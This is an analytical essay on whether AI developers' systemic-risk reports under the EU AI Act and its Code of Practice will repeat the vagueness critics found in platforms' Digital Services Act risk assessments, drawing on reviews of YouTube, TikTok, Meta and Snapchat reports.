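# Will AI developers' systemic-risk reports repeat the failures of the Digital Services Act reports?

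## Two EU duties to assess one's own systemic risk

In a systemic-risk report, a company assesses the harm that its own product could do to society at large and describes what it has done to reduce that harm. European Union (EU) law requires such assessments from two groups of firms. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, requires them from very large platforms. These are social networks, marketplaces, search engines and similar services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. The AI Act of 2024 places a comparable duty on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents.

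Under both laws, the company whose product creates the risk also writes the assessment, and the Commission supervises. Platforms published their first DSA reports in late 2024, and critics found that they described processes at length but gave little evidence. AI developers are now writing reports under a law of similar design, and some observers expect much the same problems.

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, treats the two laws as a single regulatory approach with no precedent in EU law. Earlier laws also made companies assess risks, but mostly to fundamental rights, which courts have spent decades defining. The two newer laws add risks to things like public security and the health of society as a whole, which have no settled legal meaning and which political parties disagree about. A company assessing a risk to one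 of these must first decide what would count as damage to it. Palumbo calls this power "quasi-regulatory" because legislators and public authorities normally make such choices in the EU.

### The platforms' yearly cycle

The DSA cycle begins with a risk assessment. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to look for systemic risks in the design of its service, in how the service and its algorithms function, and in how people use it. The platform must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Albert (2024) recalls in *DSA risk assessment reports* that TikTok withdrew its Lite Rewards programme in the EU after the Commission opened proceedings over a missing pre-launch assessment.

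Every assessment must cover four groups of risk, which CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, summarises as the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including media freedom; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, well-being and the protection of minors. The platform must also examine how its recommender and content moderation systems contribute to these risks. Under Article 34, the assessment must be specific to the service and take account of how severe and how probable the risks are. A report that could describe any platform, or that names a risk without indicating how severe or probable it is, is therefore hard to reconcile with the wording of the law.

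The next step is mitigation, meaning any measure to reduce a risk. Article 35 requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, and lists options such as more transparent advertising and closer work with outside researchers. Palumbo finds that neither law obliges a company to act on every risk it has identified, so the company chooses which risks to reduce and how, and the Commission can object. Outsiders therefore have few places other than the report to learn why a company acted on one risk and not another.

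An independent auditor then checks the company's compliance each year under Article 37. The European Commission's rules for these audits gave auditing firms "a special role" in judging compliance early on. Albert points out that firms such as EY and Deloitte see internal platform data that researchers and the public do not. The auditor may therefore know whether a mitigation worked even when the published report does not show this.

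Article 42, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a platform to send its reports to the European Commission and its national regulator as soon as they are complete, but gives it until three months after it receives the audit report to publish them. When it explained its audit rules, the Commission predicted that publishing the audit papers would offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". In practice, this sequence delays the public version. By Albert's count, 19 of the 25 designated services published risk assessments for the first time between 22 November and 4 December 2024, and most of these covered September 2022 to August 2023. A few companies released newer ones. A Commission representative later explained that platforms should publish their most recent assessment, which not all of them had understood.

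### The duty on AI developers

Unlike the DSA, which goes by the size of a service's audience, the AI Act classifies models by their capabilities. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online edition of the provision, puts a general-purpose model in the strictest class if it has "high impact capabilities", which are to be assessed with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes such capabilities once a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train the model. The Commission can also add a model to the class, with or without an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The law calls a model in this class a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market is its provider.

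What the provider then owes is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a reproduction of the legal text, which contains four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
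- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk closely matches Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. The duty to evaluate the model has no close counterpart there, and it is much of the reason to hope for better reports. But Article 55 does not require developers to write a risk report, publish anything or undergo a yearly independent audit.

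The report comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). These providers can rely on the chapter to meet their duties, according to the European Commission's official page on the Code, *GPAI code of practice*. Providers that do not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

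It is unclear how much legal protection a provider gains by signing the Code. Article 55 reserves the presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that a company obeys the law, for companies that follow a harmonised European standard. Until such a standard exists, providers may use the Code "to demonstrate compliance", which is weaker. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless wrote that signatories enjoy the presumption. Under Article 55's wording, the AI Office can receive a Model Report with every heading of the Code filled in and still ask whether the provider has in fact assessed the risk.

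The Code implements the legal duty through two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, a standing text on how the company assesses systemic risk and decides what level of it to accept. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, the Framework is meant to describe the processes and measures that keep risks from the company's models acceptable. The other is the Model Report, which covers a single model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the provider identifies risks and writes scenarios for them, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with the acceptance criteria in its Framework. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider must do all of this before release and update the report when the risks change. Kennedys' *Transparency,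 copyright, security*, a law firm's summary, emphasises that the provider has to show why the remaining risks are acceptable.

A Framework can consist of procedures without failing, because procedures are its subject. Findings belong in the Model Report, so a Model Report that only repeats the Framework has failed.

The two documents also have far fewer readers than the platforms' reports. Providers send the AI Office an unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it, as well as each Model Report. The public gets only high-level summaries, and only where publication is needed to reduce risk. Article 55 applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to whatever the authorities obtain, including trade secrets. Outsiders mostly have to rely on system cards, the reports on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish when they release a model.

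### What each law means by systemic risk

The DSA does not define systemic risk. It lists four groups of risks that an assessment must include and allows for others. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a risk counts as systemic only if it is tied specifically to the "high-impact capabilities" that put a general-purpose model in the strictest class. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they cause actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale down the value chain, through the many firms that build products on a model.

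CMPF considers the AI Act's notion of systemic risk precise and technical, but remote from what happens to content once it circulates. Palumbo doubts that the two laws' notions differ much in practice, because the AI Act's phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to open up a list that otherwise looks closed, and because the interests the two laws protect largely overlap. The real difference is in how the harm spreads. A platform is systemic because of its audience, whereas a sufficiently capable model can create systemic risk even with few customers.

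The two laws overlap when a company builds a general-purpose model into a very large platform. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover, a company that complies with the DSA's risk duties is presumed to satisfy the AI Act too, so one assessment may serve for both.

More troubling, according to Palumbo, neither law comes with a method for assessing systemic risk. Nobody has a general theory of how a recommender algorithm or a stream of model outputs damages a social system such as public debate, so there is no agreed way to tell when the damage has become systemic. A platform's compliance team and an AI developer's safety team have the same problem when they have to estimate the size of a risk to civic discourse. For some other risks, such as help with cyberattacks, the AI developer can at least test its model.

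### The timetable

The duties on AI providers have applied since 2 August 2025 for models released from that day on, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The European Commission could not punish anyone until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers began, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

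An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 has caused some confusion about these dates because it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for uses such as recruitment, policing or medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that those rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. By early December 2026, providers of these models had therefore been under the duty for sixteen months and had faced possible fines for four. Reports on the older models may not arrive until the summer of 2027.

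### The forecast, stated so that it could be wrong

The expectation that AI developers will repeat the platforms' failures is too vague to test easily. A testable version is that most Model Reports will describe procedures, reuse general text, and leave readers unable to tell how large a risk is or whether a mitigation worked.

"Most" means more than half, so a single excellent or poor report does not settle the forecast. A report describes procedures when it records only that staff held reviews, consulted experts and applied the Framework. Such a report is a compliance document, because it leaves out what they found. General text, or boilerplate, is wording that would stay true if someone swapped in another model, risk or year.

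The last part of the forecast matters most. A provider might write that it tested its model thoroughly for help with biological weapons and then added several layers of safeguards. That wouldn't tell a reader how much the model helped or how much of that help the safeguards removed. A passage would count against the forecast, even if surrounded by stock language, if it reported how far novices with the model outperformed novices without it on a set of laboratory tasks, and what share of dangerous requests the model answered before and after the safeguards were added. A Model Report covers several risks and may be specific about one but vague about another, so a fair count would assess each risk separately.

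The reader is someone at the AI Office who has the full document. A vague public summary is weak evidence that the full document is also vague.

One can compare the two laws without making this forecast. Palumbo combines them into one model but predicts nothing about the quality of the reports. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, saw the DSA as a warning for the AI Act two months before the AI Act came into force. They worried that a political body like the Commission could use vague notions of risk to restrict speech, which could happen even if the reports were excellent.

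The forecast also doesn't imply that anyone is dishonest. A report can be entirely true and still contain nothing about the size of a risk, while a dishonest one might be full of exact but false figures. A regulator needs access to internal records and the model itself to deal with deceit, but should respond to an honest, uninformative report by asking sharper questions and being willing to send it back.

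A report can be published in full and still lack substance, as the platforms' first round shows. Only TikTok and X visibly redacted blocks of text, according to Albert, and most other services seem to have published their whole assessments. Civil society groups still complained about a lack of substance, and the cynical explanation for the missing redactions was that the reports contained hardly anything worth hiding. Model Reports could be the opposite, confidential but full of measurements. Their confidentiality makes the forecast harder for outsiders to check, but it is not evidence that the forecast is true.

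## What the platforms' risk reports contained

The platforms' reports are often more than 100 pages long and cover dozens of risks. A short passage from Google's 2025 report, on the time children spend on YouTube, shows what most of the criticism is about.

### The screen-time tools

Google names "the risk that YouTube stimulates behavioural addictions in minors" and agrees that avoiding excessive screen time is important. It then lists its measures against the risk. By default, users under 18 get reminders to take a break and to go to bed. Google writes that these are "aimed at reinforcing healthy screentime habits" and should encourage "more active choices by recipients of YouTube's service". YouTube Kids, a separate service for children, has a timer that parents can set.

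*Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) looked for evidence in Google's report that the reminders work and found none. The report has no figures on how many minors use the reminders and no evidence that anyone watches less because of them, so everything Google wrote about them would still be true if they had no effect. The report also omits the size of the original problem, such as the share of minors who watch late at night.

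Chapman and Steinberg could go further than most reviewers because US courts have released internal company documents in lawsuits over harm to minors. In a discussion of goals for 2025, YouTube staff wrote that they "don't know if our break and bedtime reminders 'work'" and had not looked into it very deeply. The company's strategy papers from 2019 did include figures on the problem itself: US teenagers watched an average of 88 minutes a day, and about 7% of teenagers watched after midnight on school nights.

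TikTok's case is different, because TikTok had tested its tools. Its 2024 report presents "expanded screen time interventions" as one of two key initiatives for responsible digital habits, and its 2025 report again lists a screen-time dashboard, well-being prompts and a wind-down feature. In an earlier study of TikTok and Meta, Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, cite an expert witness who had seen the results of TikTok's A/B tests, which compare users who have a feature with users who don't. The tools changed minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends. Managers had agreed in advance to accept a drop of up to 5% in time spent. For the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17, who spent more than four hours a day on the app, 5% is about twelve minutes. TikTok's risk reports left out these results. (In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily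 found TikTok in breach of the DSA over addictive design, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).)

Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that the court documents have limits. Most came out through the plaintiffs' filings, before the companies had fully presented their own evidence. Some are years old, and many concern only American users. They can't establish how well a tool worked in the EU in 2025, but they show what a platform can measure, and so what it could have put in a risk report.

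### Who has read the reports

Two reviews covered nearly every service that published a report in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, the technology policy centre where Chapman and Steinberg work, published one of them, *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a four-page brief on 19 services. The brief gives no scores and draws on the institute's longer reviews of the assessments and audits. The institute found that most reports paid too little attention to the platform's own design and were vague about data, metrics and methods. Its harshest criticism was that the first round had produced no new information about the risks or about whether the mitigations worked.

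The second, an academic study called *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), had a narrower focus. It examined 19 reports from 2023, along with the first audits, to see how each company had chosen the content it checked. The choice matters because a platform that reviews only posts its users have complained about will miss whatever nobody reported, whereas a random sample can show how common a problem is. The study's summary table has 15 rows, with Google's services in a single row, and ten of the rows list the sampling method as "not clear".

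Later reviews covered fewer platforms but more than one year. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, read the reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X issued between 2023 and 2025, and checked their treatment of fundamental rights against the DSA and established standards for human rights assessments. ECNL's summary, published by EDRi as *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), lists five gaps: vague risk statements, too little attention to rights, irrelevant or missing data, no sign that consultation had changed anything, and neglect of the EU's many languages and regions.

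*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), covers the reports that platforms published in November 2025. It is limited to seven services and to risks to civic discourse and elections. The two organisations rated each company on four benchmarks, using a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong".

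| Reports | Own design as a source of risk | Breadth of civic discourse | Whether outsiders can assess mitigations | Openness about staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google Search, YouTube | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

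No company earned a "strong" rating on any benchmark, and all of them did badly on the third. Liberties and EPD published the questions behind each rating but no rule for turning the answers into a score, so another reader might well set some of these ratings one step higher or lower.

### Five defects that a reader can check

The reviewers use different categories, but their complaints about content fall into five groups. Each is paired with a question that a reader could ask about any single passage in a platform's or an AI developer's report.

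1. Vague risk statements: does the passage give the severity and probability of the risk, and the people it affects?
2. No metrics: is there a number, with enough context to interpret it?
3. No evidence that mitigations work: does the company compare the risk with and without the measure?
4. Silence on the firm's own design: does the company examine its product as a possible cause?
5. Little change between rounds: has the company learned anything since the last report?

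The evidence for the five is uneven.

#### Vague risk statements

ECNL found that platforms often make general declarations where one would expect a detailed assessment. For example, the fashion marketplace Shein writes in its 2025 report that a risk to well-being "could apply on the Marketplace" through addictive features such as unlimited scrolling, a statement that any shop with a scrolling page could make. Zalando, another fashion retailer, is more helpful on a similar risk because it explains how the harm would come about. It writes that the more people use the service, the better its algorithms can personalise what they see, and that this can expose them repeatedly to certain beauty standards and affect their mental well-being over time. Zalando does not indicate the size of the harm in this passage.

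Many platforms rate their risks, and *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares how social media companies do this. Typically, a company rates the severity and probability of a risk before any mitigation (the inherent risk) and again afterwards (the residual risk). Facebook, for instance, put child sexual abuse material at tier 5 and hate speech at tier 4 before mitigation, and both at tier 2 afterwards. Pinterest rated the spread of illegal content "possible" and "significant", which made it a medium risk before mitigation, and lowered it to a low risk after accounting for its controls.

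The charge of vagueness needs some qualification, since a risk tier is more specific than a general declaration. But the tiers are of limited use. The companies use different severity scales. Snapchat has three levels, Pinterest has four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X have five, while Google has no scale. Watolla also notes that Facebook shows a single inherent risk tier without separate scores for severity and probability. Readers can see that Facebook considers one risk larger than another, but they cannot work out how many people either risk affects or check how the company arrived at the tier.

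The balance between risk and mitigation in the reports is part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* found that Meta's first report spent far more time on mitigation than on the risks themselves. Meta matched its existing internal "problem areas" to the law's categories and then moved quickly on to its mitigations.

#### No metrics

The reports contain plenty of numbers, some of them good, so this complaint is wrong if taken literally. Snapchat checks a random sample of content every day to estimate how much breaks the rules, and states a margin of error of plus or minus 5%. Sekwenz and colleagues treat this as the best practice among the reports they read. YouTube estimates what share of all views goes to videos that violate its policies, using human reviewers and what it calls "statistically significant samples". It doesn't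 give the sample sizes or explain whether the samples include comments and short videos.

Other numbers mean little without context. TikTok reported in 2025 that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords. Chapman and Steinberg ask whether such a figure means that the tool is succeeding or failing, and readers can't tell from the report. Very large platforms have at least 45 million EU users, so the figure is roughly 6% of TikTok's EU users at most. These may be the people who most needed the filter, or hardly anyone may know that it exists. TikTok also reported removing 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy after users had reported them. That number could rise because moderation improved or because there was more such content.

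Most of the useful metrics cover content that breaks a platform's rules, which companies have measured for years and can easily sample. The reports give far fewer figures for the harder risks, which arise from lawful content or from the product itself. On civic discourse, Liberties and EPD looked for data on the variety of political content users see and on how much the recommender system amplifies it, and found neither.

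The audits don't fill the gap either. The accounting firm EY explains in its audit reports how many items it tested, for example 25 if there were more than 250 to choose from. For each item, it checked whether some attribute was present or correct. But according to Sekwenz and colleagues, the reports don't specify what those attributes were or which systemic risk they related to. Deloitte mentions mathematical models for setting its sample sizes but doesn't name them.

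#### No evidence that mitigations work

Missing evidence that mitigations work is the best documented of the five failures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found this failure in the first published set of reports, and Liberties and EPD found it in the second set at all five companies. The screen-time passages from YouTube and TikTok also lack this evidence. When Facebook moves child sexual abuse material from tier 5 to tier 2, it is claiming that its measures remove most of the risk. Readers cannot test that claim from the tiers alone, and Liberties and EPD found no measurable outcome data behind the mitigations in Meta's later reports on elections and civic discourse.

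Parental controls can reduce risk only if families use them, but Snapchat's report presents its controls, called Family Center, without disclosing how many families do. Lawyers for the plaintiffs in the US litigation put the figure at less than 0.33% of teenage users. Their source remains sealed and they give no date for it, so the number deserves caution. In an internal discussion that the court released, Snap staff described Family Center's original aim as having "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to". A 2022 presentation at YouTube suggested that only 15% of parents knew about the tools in Family Link, Google's parental-control service.

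Outsiders can occasionally check a platform's claims against other data. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) did this for the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The DSA requires platforms to log each moderation decision in a public database, with reasons. The researchers collected 1.58 billion of these records, which eight social media platforms filed between March and October 2024, and looked for changes around the vote in the number of decisions and in how long each one took. They also read the platforms' risk reports to see which election measures each platform claimed to have taken. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube reported the most, while Pinterest and LinkedIn reported fewer, saying that their users don't come for politics.

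The researchers found no meaningful sign that platforms had adapted their moderation to the election. Moderation rose a little faster on most platforms in the weeks after the vote, but the changes were small. The researchers also checked whether platforms had dealt with election posts later, and found no surge of late decisions about content from June. Among the largest spikes in moderation, one at YouTube came from fraudulent advertising and one at LinkedIn from fake job offers. Another at TikTok came from mass account suspensions, which the company described too generically for anyone to tell whether they concerned the election.

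This does not prove that the election measures failed. Some of them, such as panels that direct voters to official information, would probably leave no trace in a database of moderation decisions. The database is also unreliable. TikTok filed about a thousand times as many records as X, and X reported a delay of exactly zero between the publication of a post and its removal. Tessa and colleagues leave open whether the platforms did little or the database failed to capture what they did. Still, the one large public dataset that might have confirmed the special efforts described in the risk reports does not confirm them.

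#### Silence on the firm's own design

Article 34 covers both design and use, but reviewers found that most platforms wrote mainly about use, especially misuse. X's 2024 report describes many harms on its service as "extensions of often already rapidly evolving offline risks" and points to bad actors who would abuse any social network. Watolla argues that this shifts responsibility away from the company. Liberties and EPD found the same tendency in all the later reports they read. Platforms discussed disinformation and foreign interference at length but rarely considered whether ranking posts by engagement, or paying creators for views, might itself cause harm.

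Snapchat's first report has seven pages on physical and mental well-being, nearly all of them about harmful content. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that these pages omit three of Snap's design choices: disappearing messages, a feature that recommended adults to minors as contacts, and a map that shows where users are.

An analysis of design could examine YouTube's autoplay, for example, which starts the next video automatically. According to internal documents, autoplay raised total watch time by 4% after its launch in 2015, and on the plaintiffs' account its share of viewing roughly doubled at night. YouTube turned it off by default for users aged 13 to 17 in 2021. But the switch to turn it back on was "very prominent", according to internal descriptions quoted by the plaintiffs, while users had to look for the screen-time tools in the settings. Google's report lists measures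 against addictive behaviour but doesn't give the share of minors' viewing that comes from autoplay.

Some companies did name design as a risk in their reports, but they did not investigate it with the data they had. YouTube considered from the start whether its features could cause behavioural addiction in children. TikTok's 2025 report discusses extended use and the "rabbit holes" of similar videos that its feed can create. LinkedIn asked whether its design might make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional character protected it.

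#### Little change between rounds

The evidence here is thinner. Liberties and EPD call the second published set "a consolidation rather than a step in a learning process", and warn that reporting could become a "compliance ritual". They also found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical. That is a failure to distinguish between services rather than years, but it breaches the same expectation, because the law requires an assessment specific to each service. But they rated only the second set and described the first in words, as bad on all four benchmarks, so a modest improvement might not show up in the comparison.

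The screen-time tools are a better test because two reviews covered them in different years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute noted that YouTube listed time-management tools in its first published assessment without saying whether they reduced the risk of addiction. Chapman and Steinberg found the same omission in the 2025 report.

Google's tables of contents are very stable too. In Google (2024), the YouTube chapter opens with a description of the service and its risk profile, followed by assessment results, "2024 Highlights" and content moderation. The Google Maps chapter in Google (2025) has the same headings in the same order, except that the highlights are for 2025. A fixed structure makes it easier to compare one year with the next, so it is a fault only if the findings under the headings don't change either.

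Reviewers disagree somewhat about whether the reports have improved. ECNL, which read three years of reports, saw "some progress" but also major gaps. Chapman and Steinberg credit TikTok with including more statistics in 2025 than in 2024, but found most of them impossible to interpret. Overall, the reports seem to have grown more detailed without becoming much more informative about whether the platforms' safeguards work.

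### What the reviewers give credit for

Even the critics see some value in the reports. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the first round an important step forward, because major platforms had never before had to assess and publish how their services might contribute to risks across the EU. A public statement that YouTube may stimulate addiction in minors is useful because researchers can ask for data on it, and Google can hardly claim later that it had not thought of the problem.

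Individual reports also have strengths that are not reflected in the overall verdicts. Liberties and EPD found X's 2025 report very well structured and accessible, and clearer than its rivals' reports about two subtle risks: that people stop speaking for fear of the consequences, and that they see only views they already hold. YouTube covered a wider range of threats to elections than Google Search did, including harassment and voter suppression. TikTok explained its recommender system more clearly than before and acknowledged that it can amplify content very quickly. Sekwenz and colleagues found that AliExpress checked samples of product listings every week in several languages, focusing on high-risk categories.

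These examples are relevant to AI developers because they show how much reports can vary under a single law. Even one company's reports can be uneven. Snapchat's first report gave a margin of error for rule-breaking content, but its 2025 report gave no usage figures for the platform's parental controls. Companies seem able to write precisely about a risk when they already have a way to measure it.

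### The European Board's two reports

Platforms might have learned what a good report looks like from the European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators work with the Commission. The DSA requires the Board to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and best practices for mitigating them. The Board published its first overview in November 2025, too late to influence the second set of platform reports, which came out the same month.

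The EU's report on systemic risks would not have helped much in any case. Watolla, of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, found that it mostly summarised what platforms, researchers and civil society groups had already published. It followed the DSA's four groups of risk in order and did not analyse which risks were most common or where. It usually did not identify which platform or organisation had reported a risk, so readers could not trace statements to their sources. It listed mitigations without judging whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, and expressly declined to call any of them best practice. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* likewise noted that officials were only recapping what others had said in public.

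Watolla seems to misread the Board when she argues that it covered only harms that had already happened and ignored foreseeable ones. She cites a sentence in which the Board explains that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", but the natural reading is that the Board was describing possible harms without claiming that any had occurred. Her main complaint, that the Board summarised where it should have assessed, doesn't depend on this point. Liberties and EPD share that complaint and also worry that companies might take the Board's restraint as a sign that small procedural refinements would be enough.

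The second overview, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), came out in July 2026 and drew on the published reports of 25 services. The Board again names no best practices, explaining that the law is still at an early stage, and warns that the text is not guidance on compliance or a judgement of any company. But it is more direct about mitigation than in the first overview. Using screen-time tools as its example, the Board points out that a measure may be common because it is cheap or easy to introduce, and that a company's mention of a measure does not show that it reduces the risk.

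The Board is also clearer about design, stating that recommender systems built to maximise engagement may lead to addiction-like behaviour even when the content is harmless, and that business models based on time spent can push companies towards riskier choices. Its bibliography includes the reviews by ECNL, by Liberties and EPD, and by Chapman and Steinberg on Meta and TikTok. The EU's regulators have therefore adopted the critics' central point in general terms, without naming a report that falls short. Compliance teams can learn from the Board's text that a list of tools is not enough, but not which figures to supply instead.

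### How much weight the reviews can bear

Most of the reviewers want something from the process they are judging. Liberties, EPD and ECNL campaign for stronger protection of rights and democracy, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues for better access to platform data. Sekwenz and colleagues are academics, but they propose their own sampling method for audits and look in the reports for the information it requires. These interests make the reviewers more likely to notice what the reports omit than what they contain. But anyone can check their main complaint, for example by looking in Google's report for a figure on whether bedtime reminders work.

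The reviews also covered only the public versions of the reports. Albert found few visible redactions in the first published set, which makes this limitation less serious, but a platform may have given the Commission or its auditor supporting data that never appeared in its report. The reviews therefore show that the public can't tell whether the mitigations work, but not that nobody can. This distinction matters for any comparison with AI developers' Model Reports, which go to the AI Office in full.

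The detailed reviews mostly cover a few social networks and video services. Reviewers have examined marketplaces, app stores, pornographic sites and Wikipedia far less, though these make up much of the list of designated services. Their reports could be better or worse than those reviewed in detail. A marketplace might find it easier to report results, for example, because toy safety is easier to test than the health of public debate.

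Finally, the platforms had little help in writing a new kind of document. The Knight-Georgetown Institute blames some of the inconsistency on the lack of formal guidance from the Commission, whose rules for auditors contain no standard definitions, methods or datasets. Tech Policy Press found it unsurprising that Meta had relied on its existing internal practices. The Commission has issued guidelines on elections and, in July 2025, on the protection of minors, but ECNL was still asking in 2026 for clear instructions on which data platforms must disclose. The lack of guidance is a reasonable excuse for differences in format and risk scales, but a weaker one for TikTok's omission of a test result it already had, because the DSA itself requires mitigations to be effective.

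## The case that AI developers' reports will repeat the pattern

The case that AI developers' reports will fail as the platforms' reports did combines the work of legal scholars who have compared the two laws, sociologists who have studied how companies respond to vague duties, and critics of the AI Act's treatment of risk. No single author makes all of it. The combined argument is that both laws let a company decide what a vague public harm means. The company has reasons to write about that harm in general terms, and a supervisor who can check procedures more easily than risks will accept the result. The Code of Practice leaves the company free to write this way, and AI is so poorly understood that reliable estimates of its risks may not exist anyway.

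### One regulatory model

The forecast starts from Palumbo's view that the two laws take the same regulatory approach. This approach leaves companies to interpret disputed values and also gives them power over other people's rights, for example when a platform restricts lawful posts because it thinks they spread disinformation. The Commission influences such decisions before and after they are made, so outsiders may struggle to tell which choices were the company's own.

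Palumbo is mainly worried about legitimacy, asking whether the EU treaties allow lawmakers to hand political choices to companies at all. That concern doesn't by itself show that the reports will be uninformative. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, comes closest to showing why they would be. Most of the harms in the DSA are continuing, diffuse effects of a business, whereas people usually think of a risk as a harmful event that may or may not happen. Researchers disagree even about how common these harms are and what causes them. When nobody agrees on what good civic discourse is, estimating the probability of damage to it is "on some level arbitrary". The parties with the most expertise and money will then settle the matter in practice. Griffin expects the result to be "highly favourable" to the large corporations that the law is meant to regulate.

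A platform assessing its risk to civic discourse could count the false election posts it removed, measure the range of political views each user sees, or survey users' trust in elections. Each choice defines the harm differently, and the platform can pick the one it already measures. The platforms' reports are consistent with this, since most of their useful figures were about rule-breaking content, which companies had counted for years.

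The word "systemic" gives companies similar leeway. Palumbo finds two plausible readings. A risk may be systemic because it comes from a large technical system, or because it damages a social system that many people depend on. An AI developer that took the first reading could test whether its model manipulates individual volunteers. Under the second, it would also have to study what happens to public debate when millions of people consult the same model, which is much harder. Palumbo thinks both readings apply but admits the question is open.

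However, similar laws need not produce similar reports. Whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen is a question about an event, and a laboratory test can partly answer it, so Griffin's argument has much less force for that risk. She also points out that detailed regulation of online media is open to political abuse, which gives lawmakers a reason to keep platforms' duties vague. That reason doesn't apply to pathogens. Palumbo notes that the power over other people's rights is most evident in the DSA, and that scholars have so far described the mixing of public and private decisions only for platforms.

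The same legal form has also spread well beyond technology. Griffin and Fornasari (2025) find a "strikingly similar" approach in the EU's 2024 law on human rights and environmental harm in companies' supply chains. If lawmakers use one form for such different subjects, we can't infer much from the form alone about the quality of any particular set of reports. The comparison with platforms is strongest for AI risks that resemble the platforms' own, such as risks to public debate or fundamental rights.

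### The cost of being specific

A company that describes its risks precisely also creates evidence against itself. Suppose Google had reported what share of minors watch YouTube after midnight and that bedtime reminders made no difference. The DSA requires effective measures, so the Commission could have quoted the passage when asking why Google had not done more. Parents suing Google could have quoted it to show that the company knew about the risk. The actual report explains only what the reminders are for, so it is of little use to either.

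American courts have already released internal discussions in which YouTube and Snap staff were frank about their safety tools. A lawyer who has read them has good reason to prefer general wording in the next report.

AI developers face the same problem. A provider that reports blocking 97 of 100 dangerous requests also discloses that three got through. If someone later uses the model in an attack, the report shows that the provider knew about the gap when it released the model. The AI Act's confidentiality rules help only a little. The AI Office reads the full report and is part of the institution that can fine the provider. And because the rules bind the authorities, they may not stop a court elsewhere from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

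The best published support for this argument comes from privacy law. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products. He argues that companies often build paper trails and checklists to reduce the risk of lawsuits and investigations rather than to protect consumers better. But his evidence is about what companies add to the record, and the forecast depends on them leaving things out, so the claim that lawyers keep figures out of risk reports is an inference. TikTok's omission of its screen-time tests is consistent with that claim, but the people who wrote the report may not have known about the tests, or may have thought that nobody expected the report to include them.

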